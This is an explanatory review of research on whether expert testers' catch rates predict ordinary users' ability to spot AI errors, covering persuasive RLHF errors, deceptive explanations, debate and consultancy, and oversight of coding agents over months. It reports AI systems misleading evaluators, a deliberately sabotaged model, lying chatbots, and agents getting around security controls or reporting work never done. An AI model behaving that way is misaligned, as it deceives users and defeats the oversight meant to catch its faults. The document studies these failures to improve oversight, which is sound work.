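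The critics reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human evaluations. They found that the programming task's training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. They also accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

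Their criticism weakens the claim that RLHF normally makes models misleading. It does much less to weaken the finding that experienced evaluators missed many more wrong outputs once those outputs became more persuasive. But Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different skill, so we can't tell from their results whether novices' accuracy would have fallen further.

Polished errors may also differ from the deceptive outputs that researchers create on purpose. An automated detector identified a deliberately sabotaged model's bad programs almost perfectly, but a similar detector did little better than chance on the polished errors. Human reviewers could show the same gap, in which case a test with deliberately deceptive outputs would poorly predict how many polished errors they catch.

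### False explanations and persuasive advice

Explanations can make people believe false claims more strongly. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated news headlines or trivia from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). They then saw an AI's sometimes incorrect verdict on each statement and could revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

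A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, but this may be partly because people who already believe a true headline have little room to believe it more.

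Reasoning skill gave no detectable protection. The researchers measured it roughly, with three puzzles from an extended version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, so they could have missed a modest benefit. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline did no better when the AI gave a wrong verdict without an explanation. When it added a deceptive explanation, they believed false headlines slightly more than others did (0.18 points for each standard deviation of self-rated knowledge). This doesn't show that real knowledge is harmful, because participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, and a convincing explanation may have made them feel better informed.

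Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation didn't logically support the verdict, so some participants probably noticed the faulty logic. With true headlines, there was no clear difference. A better model would presumably write fewer explanations with this flaw than GPT-3 did.

People can question an AI in conversation and still fail to notice that its advice is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for an assigned answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each discussion. An AI that had argued for right answers persuaded these participants 67% of the time, and one that had argued for wrong answers persuaded them 21% of the time.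 Among participants who didn't get this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so they hadn't learned to distrust the AI that misled them.

Jones and colleagues found that true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already very confident in their own answer. People who reported on a questionnaire that they enjoy thinking hard resisted persuasion best. This is compatible with the finding about reasoning skill, because a person may be able to reason well but not bother to when the AI sounds sure.

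Expert testers who have an answer key get this feedback at once, while users often have to wait for it.

### How well people detect lies

Research on how well people detect each other's lies provides a baseline. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 people who judged whether strangers were lying, without special training or equipment. On average, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They identified 47% of lies and 61% of truths, and their average d′ was 0.24. They did about as well with written transcripts as with sound recordings, so the lack of a voice may not make judging a chatbot much harder.

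In 20 comparisons where both groups judged the same statements, people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges and auditors, were no more accurate than others. The difference was −0.025 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.105 to 0.055), so a meaningful advantage is unlikely. Across all the studies, the professionals called statements truthful slightly less often (52% of the time instead of 56%), so their experience may have made them more suspicious but no better at telling lies from truth.

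*A Few Can Catch a Liar* reports an exception, in which two law-enforcement groups and a select group of clinical psychologists were highly accurate at judging videotapes. Bond and DePaulo doubt such results in general, because an occasional high score can be expected by chance when a test contains only a few statements. Structured methods have better support. According to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), accuracy can reach about 70% when people use techniques such as systematically analyzing a statement's content or using evidence strategically during questioning.

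People seem to be about as bad at detecting deceptive AI as they are at detecting human liars. In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) ran an online detective game in which players questioned two chatbots, one of which was allowed to lie, about an incident such as an offensive email sent from a festival's account. In 415 completed games, players identified the chatbot that was allowed to lie 56.6% of the time. For a choice between two options, that is a d′ of about 0.23, almost the same as for human liars.

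The game's deceptive chatbot was briefer, less helpful and more hesitant than the honest one, and a simple rule based on such signs identified it 75.6% of the time. Players apparently ignored these signs, although they knew that one of the two chatbots was deceptive. Ordinary users get no such warning and usually have no honest chatbot for comparison.

Teaching people a simple rule for spotting lies might help until models stop giving the signs it relies on. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) tested such a rule for written statements with 981 people. Using the rule, they did slightly better than chance on the original statements but not on versions rewritten to make lies look truthful. But the gap between their truthfulness ratings for true and false statements fell only from 0.30 to 0.21 standard deviations, so the rule may have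 lost only some of its value.

### Whether deception narrows the gap

Police officers and auditors have experience with liars, but in these experiments they usually had no independent knowledge of the facts. A pharmacist who reads a false claim about a drug can reject it without detecting a lie if she knows the right dose. The advanced radiology residents likewise recognised wrong risk estimates because they knew what the findings meant. The difference in how deception affects experts and users therefore depends on whether they judge an output by its manner or its content.

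If the two kinds of evidence are independent and a reviewer weighs them well, their sensitivities combine as

$$d'_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{(d'_{\text{manner}})^2 + (d'_{\text{content}})^2}$$

Suppose that experts and users both get a d′ of 0.8 from manner, while experts get 1.5 from content and users get 0.3. The table shows the resulting catch rates if each group wrongly rejects 10% of sound outputs. In the last row, the output also passes the checks that experts have time for, which reduces their d′ from content to 0.4.

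| Output | Expert | User |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | 66% | 33% |
| Error that looks right | 59% | 16% |
| Error that looks right and passes quick checks | 19% | 16% |

These invented numbers show how deception can widen or narrow the gap between the expert and the user. When polish removes only the cues in how an output is written, the expert goes from catching twice as many faults as the user to catching more than three times as many. When the expert's checks fail too, the expert does nearly as badly as the user.

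The programming students came closer to the last row. They had relevant skills and could run the programs, but they still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones after training. With more time, experts could write more thorough tests, like the benchmark's own, which people designed without time limits. No experiment described here gave the same deceptive AI outputs to experts and lay people, so the evidence for either outcome is indirect. It suggests deception widens the gap between the two groups when experts have the time and means to check the facts, and narrows it when experts must judge quickly.

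A developer who lets experts examine each output at length will probably find a larger gap than one who gives them three minutes. In either case, a catch rate measured on honest errors will overstate how often people catch misleading ones. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most capable models are also becoming harder to monitor.

Users may still discover some faults that testers miss, because training on testers' approval favors errors that pass the testers' checks. A program that works on an evaluator's three small examples may crash when a shop owner runs it on a year of sales. Similarly, Bond and DePaulo note that people usually discover lies days to months later, through evidence or other people. A shop owner who discovers a fault that late may already have used the program to file a tax return.

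## Whether AI assistance and training close the gap

A shop owner who can't write thorough tests for a program could have another AI system write them in seconds. Scalable oversight is the study of methods like this, which help people judge AI outputs they couldn't judge well unaided. If such help let users see the faults that experts see, results from expert testers would predict much better what users will catch. Training might have a similar effect if it taught users when to be suspicious.

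### Sandwiching

The usual way to test such help goes back to a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and is known as sandwiching. The model sits between two groups of people, because it knows more than the non-experts who oversee it while experts can still check its answers. The non-experts work on a task with the model's help and without consulting the experts. Researchers then score them against the experts' answers. One way to express the result is the share of the gap that the help closes:

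$$\text{share closed} = \frac{N_{\text{aided}} - N_{\text{alone}}}{E - N_{\text{alone}}}$$

Here $N$ is the non-experts' accuracy and $E$ is the experts'. If experts score 90% and help raises non-experts from 40% to 60%, the help closes 40% of the gap.

Sandwiching studies measure whether help improves the weaker group's performance. They usually use experts only to supply the answer key, so they don't show whether experts' results predict those of the weaker group. Suppose an aid raises users' catch rate from 20% to 40% and expert testers' from 60% to 80%. The aid helps both groups, but a developer who tests it on experts will still overestimate users' catch rate by 40 points.

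In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues published an influential sandwiching experiment in which people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and doubted that people had learned to judge the model's answers. On questions of factual knowledge, people did best when they didn't talk to the model, and the odds of a correct answer were 7% lower with each additional message. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that talking to the model made people's answers worse. But it is consistent with people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise copying the model's.

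That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses among four options on the rest, which gives 55 right answers. The model gets 70 right and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person copies the model's answers to the other 60 questions, they get 40 + 0.7 × 60, or 82, right. They also correct 12 of the model's 30 errors, all on questions they could answer without the model. If a better model made mistakes only on questions they couldn't answer, they would correct none.

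The strategy can't explain everything Bowman's group found. Their other task used questions about long stories that people had no time to read in full, and on that task Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy.

### Critique, debate and consultancy

Researchers have proposed more structured ways to use an AI system's help. In each, a judge has to decide whether an answer is right.

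- In critique, one model answers a question. A second model says whether it agrees and gives its reasons. The judge reads both and decides.
- In debate, two models defend opposing answers. They write their opening arguments, read each other's, and reply for a fixed number of rounds. The judge then picks an answer.
- In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer. The judge can ask it questions before accepting or rejecting the answer.

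Consultancy is mainly a baseline for the other two, but it is also what most chatbot users already do. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) likens deciding whether to accept one model's answer to consultancy. In many experiments, researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it would give on its own, so a judge who always agrees scores as well as the model does. Open consultancy is closer to everyday use and much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method had beaten it with human judges and a leading model as the consultant.

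*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy on programming problems and logic puzzles, using weaker AI models instead of people as judges. Adding a critic helped the judge in three of five model pairings. The judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones hardly any more often. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

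In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's assessment instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but if people behave similarly, critique could widen the gap between experts and users. A programmer can test a critique by running the input that supposedly crashes the program, but someone who can't code can only decide which of the two models to believe.

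Zhang and colleagues propose giving people checks small enough to do themselves. Their example is a conference organiser who asks whether a schedule has conflicts and then compares randomly chosen requirements with the records of speakers and rooms. If one of 20 requirements is violated, checking ten at random finds the violation half the time. More checks catch more faults but also give the person more chances to make a mistake. An organiser who wrongly sees a conflict in 2% of checks would reject a sound schedule about 18% of the time after ten checks. The method should narrow the gap wherever each small check needs no expertise, as with room bookings. Zhang and colleagues tested it only in simulations without people.

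### How an average can hide lost corrections

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on helping people with tasks of this kind. The experiment collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including questions about facts and cultures, reasoning puzzles, plans for a household robot, and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. Three raters judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

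Some raters worked alone. Others saw three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in random order, each with a short rationale but without the model's confidence. A third group worked through subtasks with Gemini 3 Flash, which split the question into parts, filled in those it was confident about, left the rest to the rater, and combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

Accuracy was 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. On those figures, help made little difference. But overall accuracy combines accuracy when the model is right ($a_R$) and when it is wrong ($a_W$), weighted by the model's error rate $e$:

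$$\text{accuracy} = (1-e)\,a_R + e\,a_W$$

Oversight depends on $a_W$, because $a_W$ covers the items where a person can correct the model. The table's figures for $a_R$ follow from the published averages.

| Condition | Model right ($a_R$) | Model wrong ($a_W$) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, items split by Sonnet's answers | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Three candidate answers from Sonnet | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
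| Alone, items split by Gemini's answers | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items. Out of every 1,000 items, raters who saw its candidate answers got about 48 more right among those Sonnet answered correctly and about 56 fewer right among those it answered incorrectly. Their average accuracy therefore barely changed, even though they corrected far fewer of Sonnet's errors.

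With a more accurate model, the average would be even more misleading. If the model were wrong on only 5% of items and the rates in the table stayed the same, candidate answers would raise overall accuracy from about 74% to 80%. A developer could report this six-point gain even though the aid had cut the share of errors corrected from 37% to 21%.

Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational because they collected the conditions in separate studies over a month and can't establish from their records that they assigned raters at random. More careful people could have ended up in the unaided condition. But that would not easily explain why the aided raters did better on the items the model got right, as we'd expect if people were copying the model. Averaged over the eight sets of items, individual raters' accuracy on items the model got wrong was 12.6 points lower with candidate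 answers and 10.8 points lower with subtasks, so the fall isn't a product of combining three people's answers.

Showing people a correct alternative rarely led them to choose it. In the deception items, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, only 11% of those who picked a listed answer picked the right one. They weren't told which answer was Sonnet's top one, but the rationales may have revealed it. In one conversation, an assistant told a user that an eating disorder was "statistically less likely" for them, which assumes the user is a man, and then denied having any information about the user's gender. All three unaided raters called this deceptive, but only one of the three who saw Sonnet's candidates did.

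With subtasks, raters did less themselves than the name implies. On the questions about cultures, Gemini had filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

### Deception and unsafe plans

Both aids made raters less accurate on the detailed robot plans that were unsafe. Unaided raters were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for those given candidate answers and 84.9% for those given subtasks. Both aids made raters more accurate on the safe plans, so they seem to have made people more willing to approve. Testing such an aid mainly on safe plans would therefore make it look effective.

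Lay people know a good deal about what is dangerous in a kitchen, and unaided people caught unsafe tasks that Sonnet missed. On one group of these tasks, they refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet refused only two that they had accepted.

On transcripts of AI agents that might be sabotaging their task, subtasks raised accuracy from about 61% to 72%, the same as Gemini's own accuracy. On the deception items, subtasks changed accuracy by only about one percentage point.

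In an earlier version of the method, described in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to split the questions into subtasks. Judgments aided by these subtasks scored 0% on all three sets of deception items, though the number of items was small because the researchers collected aided judgments only where the model was least confident. GPT-5-mini had divided up the subject of each conversation. If a possibly deceptive assistant was giving gardening advice, the subtasks were about gardening, and none covered whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. An ordinary user who asks a chatbot to help check another chatbot's answer could run into the same problem, because they would see only the questions the helper generated.

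Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers. On these low-confidence items, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. They didn't clearly get better or worse at correcting the model, whereas in the later experiment they clearly got worse.

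### Evidence without a verdict

The best result for an aid comes from an experiment that withheld the AI's opinion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Different groups of raters saw different parts of its work.

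The researchers focused on 280 sentences where the fact-checker had low confidence. When its verdict was right, raters who saw only its search results and quotations were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When its verdict was wrong, the two groups were right 64.0% and 61.5% of the time. That second difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the evidence harmed accuracy. Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when it was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

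One group saw a single-turn debate, with one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". The debate neither helped nor hurt, and Jain and colleagues suspect people may have ignored it.

Recchia and colleagues' own experiment shows that evidence can also mislead. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first gave an estimate. They then saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the participants also received questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

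GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. People with the guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so after about 16 hours of research, neither group did better than if they had always agreed with GPT-4. Giving their own estimate first didn't prevent this, just as a similar precaution failed in the heart-sound trial.

After their research, people were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that fits existing beliefs. One participant wrote that nothing in the research had "specifically disputed" the AI's answer and concluded that it must be correct.

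Finding no contradiction is stronger evidence that an answer is right when the search was more likely to find one if the answer was wrong. If a non-expert has a 20% chance of finding the flaw in a wrong answer about surgery, then after an unsuccessful search the probability that GPT-4 is right should rise only from 75% to 79% (0.75 / 0.95). For a surgeon with a 90% chance, it could rise to 97%. The guidance didn't make up for the non-expert's disadvantage, since subject experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's research questions on the items it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

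The two experiments differ in ways that may explain their results. Jain's raters checked one sentence against short quotations and never saw the verdict. The freelancers saw the verdict first and then had to find and interpret legal or medical sources themselves. A chatbot that shows its sources below a confident answer resembles the freelancers' setup more than Jain's.

The benefit of evidence also depended on the rater's skill. Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters. With practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped, and the full display with verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing the same aid on a weaker and a stronger group. A developer who tested the evidence display on practised raters might have dropped an aid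 that would have helped beginners.

Another way to use AI help is to send people only the answers the AI is unsure about. Jain and colleagues accepted the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was high and otherwise used the majority vote of evidence-aided raters. This raised accuracy from 87.7% for the fact-checker alone to 91.3%. But the fact-checker was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences, and only about 111 of those errors went to people. The fact-checker made the rest, more than half, with high confidence, so no reviewer, expert or not, would have seen them. Shi and colleagues tried many such rules on a wider range of tasks, and on average the rules did no better than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

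### Debate with human judges

Human judges did improve after a longer form of debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Non-experts chose the statement they believed, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns, and then chose again.

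Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, where a single copy defended an assigned statement and people could question it, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance.

The improvement is uncertain. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate condition, so the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points either way and might be no better than guessing. The judges also started below 50%, so some of the rise could be a return towards chance. The final scores for debate and consultancy are only about 1.2 standard errors apart.

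Accuracy also rose in a second group of about 127 people, from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debates and before they discussed them with others. Together, the two groups were right about 61% of the time after the debates, clearly better than guessing. Judges' confidence helped predict their accuracy, since those who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 were right about three quarters of the time.

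Even so, these results don't show that debate would help someone who uses a good chatbot. The consultant defended a false statement in half of the sessions, as in the harder-to-trust form of consultancy. Judges who are right 61% of the time after a debate would do better to agree with a chatbot that is right 90% of the time. To help, debate would have to lead people to reject more of the chatbot's wrong answers than open consultancy does, without making them reject too many of its right ones. In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues with GPT-3.5, people who could chat with the model and also read one-turn debates were right 73% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone.

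### Who took part

None of these experiments gave the same aid to experts and lay people.

| Study | Participants | Main differences from everyday use | Who received the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 416 raters from a pool that the recruiting site Prolific keeps for AI tasks | Paid to judge; many items chosen because models fail on them | One pool |
| Jain and colleagues | Prolific raters screened for general competence | Paid to check single sentences | One pool, before and after practice |
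| Recchia and colleagues | 106 freelancers who had completed a trial task | About 20 minutes of research per question, chatbots forbidden | One pool |
| Xu and colleagues | More than 420 lay people from Prolific | Exam questions and puzzles; aid only where the model was unsure | One pool |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 people from Prolific over five conditions | Choice between two statements that researchers supplied | One pool |

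Most of the participants know about as much as ordinary users, but their situation is closer to that of trained evaluators because they were instructed and paid to judge. The experiments therefore test whether an aid helps people notice faults when they are already looking for them. An ordinary user, such as someone planning a holiday, would also have to open the aid and read it, so the average gain is proportional to how often they do. If an aid raised the chance of noticing a fault from 40% to 50%, but a user opened it for only one answer in ten, their average chance would rise to 41%.

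Xu and colleagues warn that results with experts could be very different, particularly on questions that need specialist knowledge. Experts might gain less from quotations because they already know the facts, or more because they can tell which quotation settles the question. If experts gain more than users do, an expert test will overestimate users' performance by more with the quotations than without them, and if experts gain less, it will overestimate by less.

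### Teaching people where a model fails

One way to train users is to teach them which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues found that such lessons made people more accurate at classifying images with an AI's help, but not at answering exam questions with a language model's help.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason. They measured each failure pattern by its coverage, which is the share of all the model's errors that fit the pattern, and its error ratio, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones among questions that fit. They counted a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning that at least a third of the answers were wrong.

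In a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five such error patterns, which covered 37.6% of its errors, and the newer GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. Automatic methods for finding these patterns gave mixed results, so earlier lessons may have taught people the wrong ones.

The lesson can help students avoid only the errors that fit the pattern it teaches. A student who learned GPT-4o's pattern perfectly, and otherwise trusted the model, would avoid at most 11.2% of its errors. At an error ratio of 0.5, two of every three answers the student distrusted would be right. The lesson would also need updating with each new model, and better models may have fewer patterns large enough to teach.

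Stringham and colleagues then ran a user study in which teaching made people better at predicting when the model would fail, but didn't make their answers more accurate when they used it. A person can learn that a model is bad at a type of algebra without being able to do the algebra. Prediction is still useful to someone who can ask a teacher or leave the question unanswered, but it helps much less if they have to answer on their own.

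### Short courses in AI literacy

Broader lessons teach people how AI systems work and how to use them critically. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students used a language model on a science task, at least in the short term. Students without the workshop often struggled to write good prompts and to challenge unsatisfactory answers. The researchers don't expect two hours to produce lasting expertise, and they recommend measuring students' behavior as well as their self-reports.

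Many evaluations rely on self-reports. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model in training and then rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 points on average, compared with 51.4 for 133 people in a control group. The difference was moderate, at just under 0.6 standard deviations. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, perhaps because both had learned about AI's limitations. Neither result shows that people would reject more wrong answers. In the experiment with law-school admission questions, people who knew more about AI were worse at judging how well they had done with it.

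Training could also raise the share of faulty answers people catch merely by making them distrust every answer, so a trial of training has to include sound answers too.

For *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a course that taught 87 educators in higher education to write instructions for chatbots, evaluate their outputs and recognise their limits. The educators then built and tested chatbots, 36 of which reached end users. The researchers compared the educators' test messages with what the users later typed.

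The educators had mostly tried routine requests, and they seldom revised a chatbot and retested it. They also specified what it should do more often than what it should not do. Their tests missed 74% of the users' adversarial behavior, meaning attempts to make a chatbot do something it shouldn't, even though they were teachers testing tools for education and had just taken a course on evaluating AI. Judging the answers they saw more accurately would not have helped, because their tests never produced the answers that these adversarial users would get.

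## How oversight changes over months of use

Few users take a course in checking AI, but many get months of practice. A trial before release usually lasts minutes or hours, so it can't show how that practice changes their ability to catch faults. Suppose that new users catch 30% of an agent's faults and that their catch rate drops to 15% after 50 sessions. If faults occur evenly across sessions, someone who stops after 60 sessions catches 27.5% of them overall, close to the 30% measured in the trial. Someone who continues to 750 sessions catches only 16%. If practice instead raised the catch rate to 60%, the heavy user would catch 58%, and the trial would have greatly underestimated that rate. In both cases, a trial with newcomers is more accurate for light users, although heavy users encounter far more faults.

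### More freedom and more interruptions

Experienced Claude Code users rely less on manual approval than new users do, but they interrupt the agent more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is a stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

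Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Passi and Singh describe three ways to oversee an agent besides approving its actions: setting the task and its limits beforehand, monitoring the work, and auditing it afterwards. Someone who no longer approves commands may still read every change before using it.

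The less comforting reading is that users come to trust the agent because nothing has visibly gone wrong, whether or not it deserves their trust. A month after publishing its analysis, Anthropic attributed approval fatigue to constant permission requests. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often, even though they grant the agent much more freedom. Both readings can be partly right, since a person may stop reading permission requests and start watching the results more closely.

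Usage logs can't show whether users get better or worse at catching faults, because they don't record the faults that nobody noticed. For example, two users could each have 1,000 turns, 100 of them with a serious fault, and each interrupt 90 turns. The first might interrupt 80 faulty turns and 10 sound ones, while the second interrupts 10 faulty turns and 80 sound ones, mostly because the agent is slow. Both would have an interruption rate of 9%, but the first would catch 80% of the faults and the second 10%.

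Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32%, users corrected the agent or supplied missing technical context, which could be something they had forgotten to mention. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% could therefore mean that users notice more mistakes or that they lose patience sooner. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that some of the increase in automatic approval may just be people changing a default setting they never liked.

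The experienced users may also have been unlike other users from the start. The data cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published in mid-February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who lost work because of the agent in their first week may have quit long before reaching 750 sessions.

Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic interprets this favorably too, saying that staff got better results while needing to step in less. It may be right about both groups, but if a rise and a fall in interventions can both count as good news, we can't learn much about oversight from the intervention rate.

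If a claim about oversight is based on approvals, the protection it describes will probably decline slightly over months of use. If users caught dangerous commands at the same 13.6% rate as Anthropic's hired testers, approvals would stop about 11% of those commands among users who skip approvals in 20% of sessions, and about 8% among those who skip them in 40%. Better monitoring could easily make up that three-point difference when a fault develops slowly, as when the agent builds on a wrong assumption, but it can't help when a command deletes files before the user notices.

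Anthropic warns that the move from approving to watching may be slower or take another form outside software development, where checking an output can require as much expertise as producing it. A programmer can run the agent's code, but someone whose agent has filled in an insurance claim may learn of a mistake only when the insurer refuses to pay. The pattern may already be out of date for Claude Code, because people who started after Anthropic made auto mode the default may never go through a period of approving each step.

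### How practitioners decide what to watch

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners about their use of agents, followed by a survey of 115. Most respondents adjust their scrutiny to the risk. About 77% check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, 64% do so when a request is unexpected, and 70% watch the agent more closely when the work is important or risky. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it gives the least scrutiny to harmful commands that look routine, like the "analyze" script that most players of the browser game let through.

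Users also become less attentive as they get used to an agent. In the survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they oversee the agent less after it has performed reliably several times. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, noticed that the requests were much alike, and "stopped caring". Another, with three hours to deliver, would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Becoming more cautious seems rarer, though one interviewee did so after reading horror stories about agents.

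These are self-reports from volunteers, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the 33.6% is too low. Respondents may well overstate how careful they are, since 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully.

A good track record justifies checking an agent less only if the user would have noticed its mistakes. Consider an agent that makes a serious mistake in one task out of ten. A user who catches every mistake has a 12% chance of seeing none in 20 tasks (0.9²⁰), while a user who catches a fifth of them has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰). The agent looks more reliable to the user who catches fewer mistakes, so that user has more apparent reason to relax. This could make small initial differences between users grow over the months, in which case a trial on the first day would miss most of the eventual gap.

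About half of the respondents limit in advance what the agent can do. A rule that keeps an agent out of a folder works as well after months of use as on the first day, if the user thought of the right rule. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Policies that participants wrote beforehand blocked less overreach than approving each action did, and participants had explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred.

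Some proposed permission systems learn from a user's past decisions. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, so such a system could treat a tired user's approvals as a preference and stop requesting approval. The user's catch rate for those actions at the approval step would then fall to zero and stay there, even once the user was rested.

### Which failures users learn to notice

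People can learn from practice only about failures they notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way the user didn't expect. They sorted failure reports from 163,487 Reddit posts about agents into 23 kinds, such as ignoring an instruction, running on without progress, or reporting work the agent never did. They then asked 73 people who often use agents to read short scenarios, with each person seeing five of these kinds. For each kind, participants said whether they had experienced it and rated how serious and how noticeable it was.

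Participants generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice. Across the 23 kinds of failure, the rank correlation between seriousness and noticeability was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. Participants rated getting around a security control and exposing private information as clearly more serious than the rest. Five of 17 people had experienced the first and 1 of 14 the second, compared with 13 of 16 for excessive flattery or apology. The low counts for the two serious failures are hard to interpret, because someone who didn't notice their agent leaking a file would have answered no.

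People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it about half a point easier to notice, on a five-point scale, than people who only considered it plausible. They also rated it 0.6 points less serious and were more willing to keep delegating. Part of this looks like learning. One participant, who had discarded an agent's unwanted changes and redone the fix by hand, now reviews every change before accepting it instead of trusting the agent's summary. But experience may also make people complacent, or the failures they experienced may have been mild. Mittal and colleagues recruited only frequent users, so their sample excluded people who had given up on agents after a disaster.

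Participants judged how noticeable a failure would be, but nobody tested whether they noticed one, so these results don't measure a catch rate. They do suggest that how oversight changes with use depends on the kind of failure. Regular users probably get better at catching common, visible failures, such as an agent repeating the same steps, because they get feedback on those every week. They have little chance to get better at catching rare, hidden ones, and growing confidence could make them worse at it. A developer who tested only visible failures might see users improve for months while their catch rate for leaked data stayed the same.

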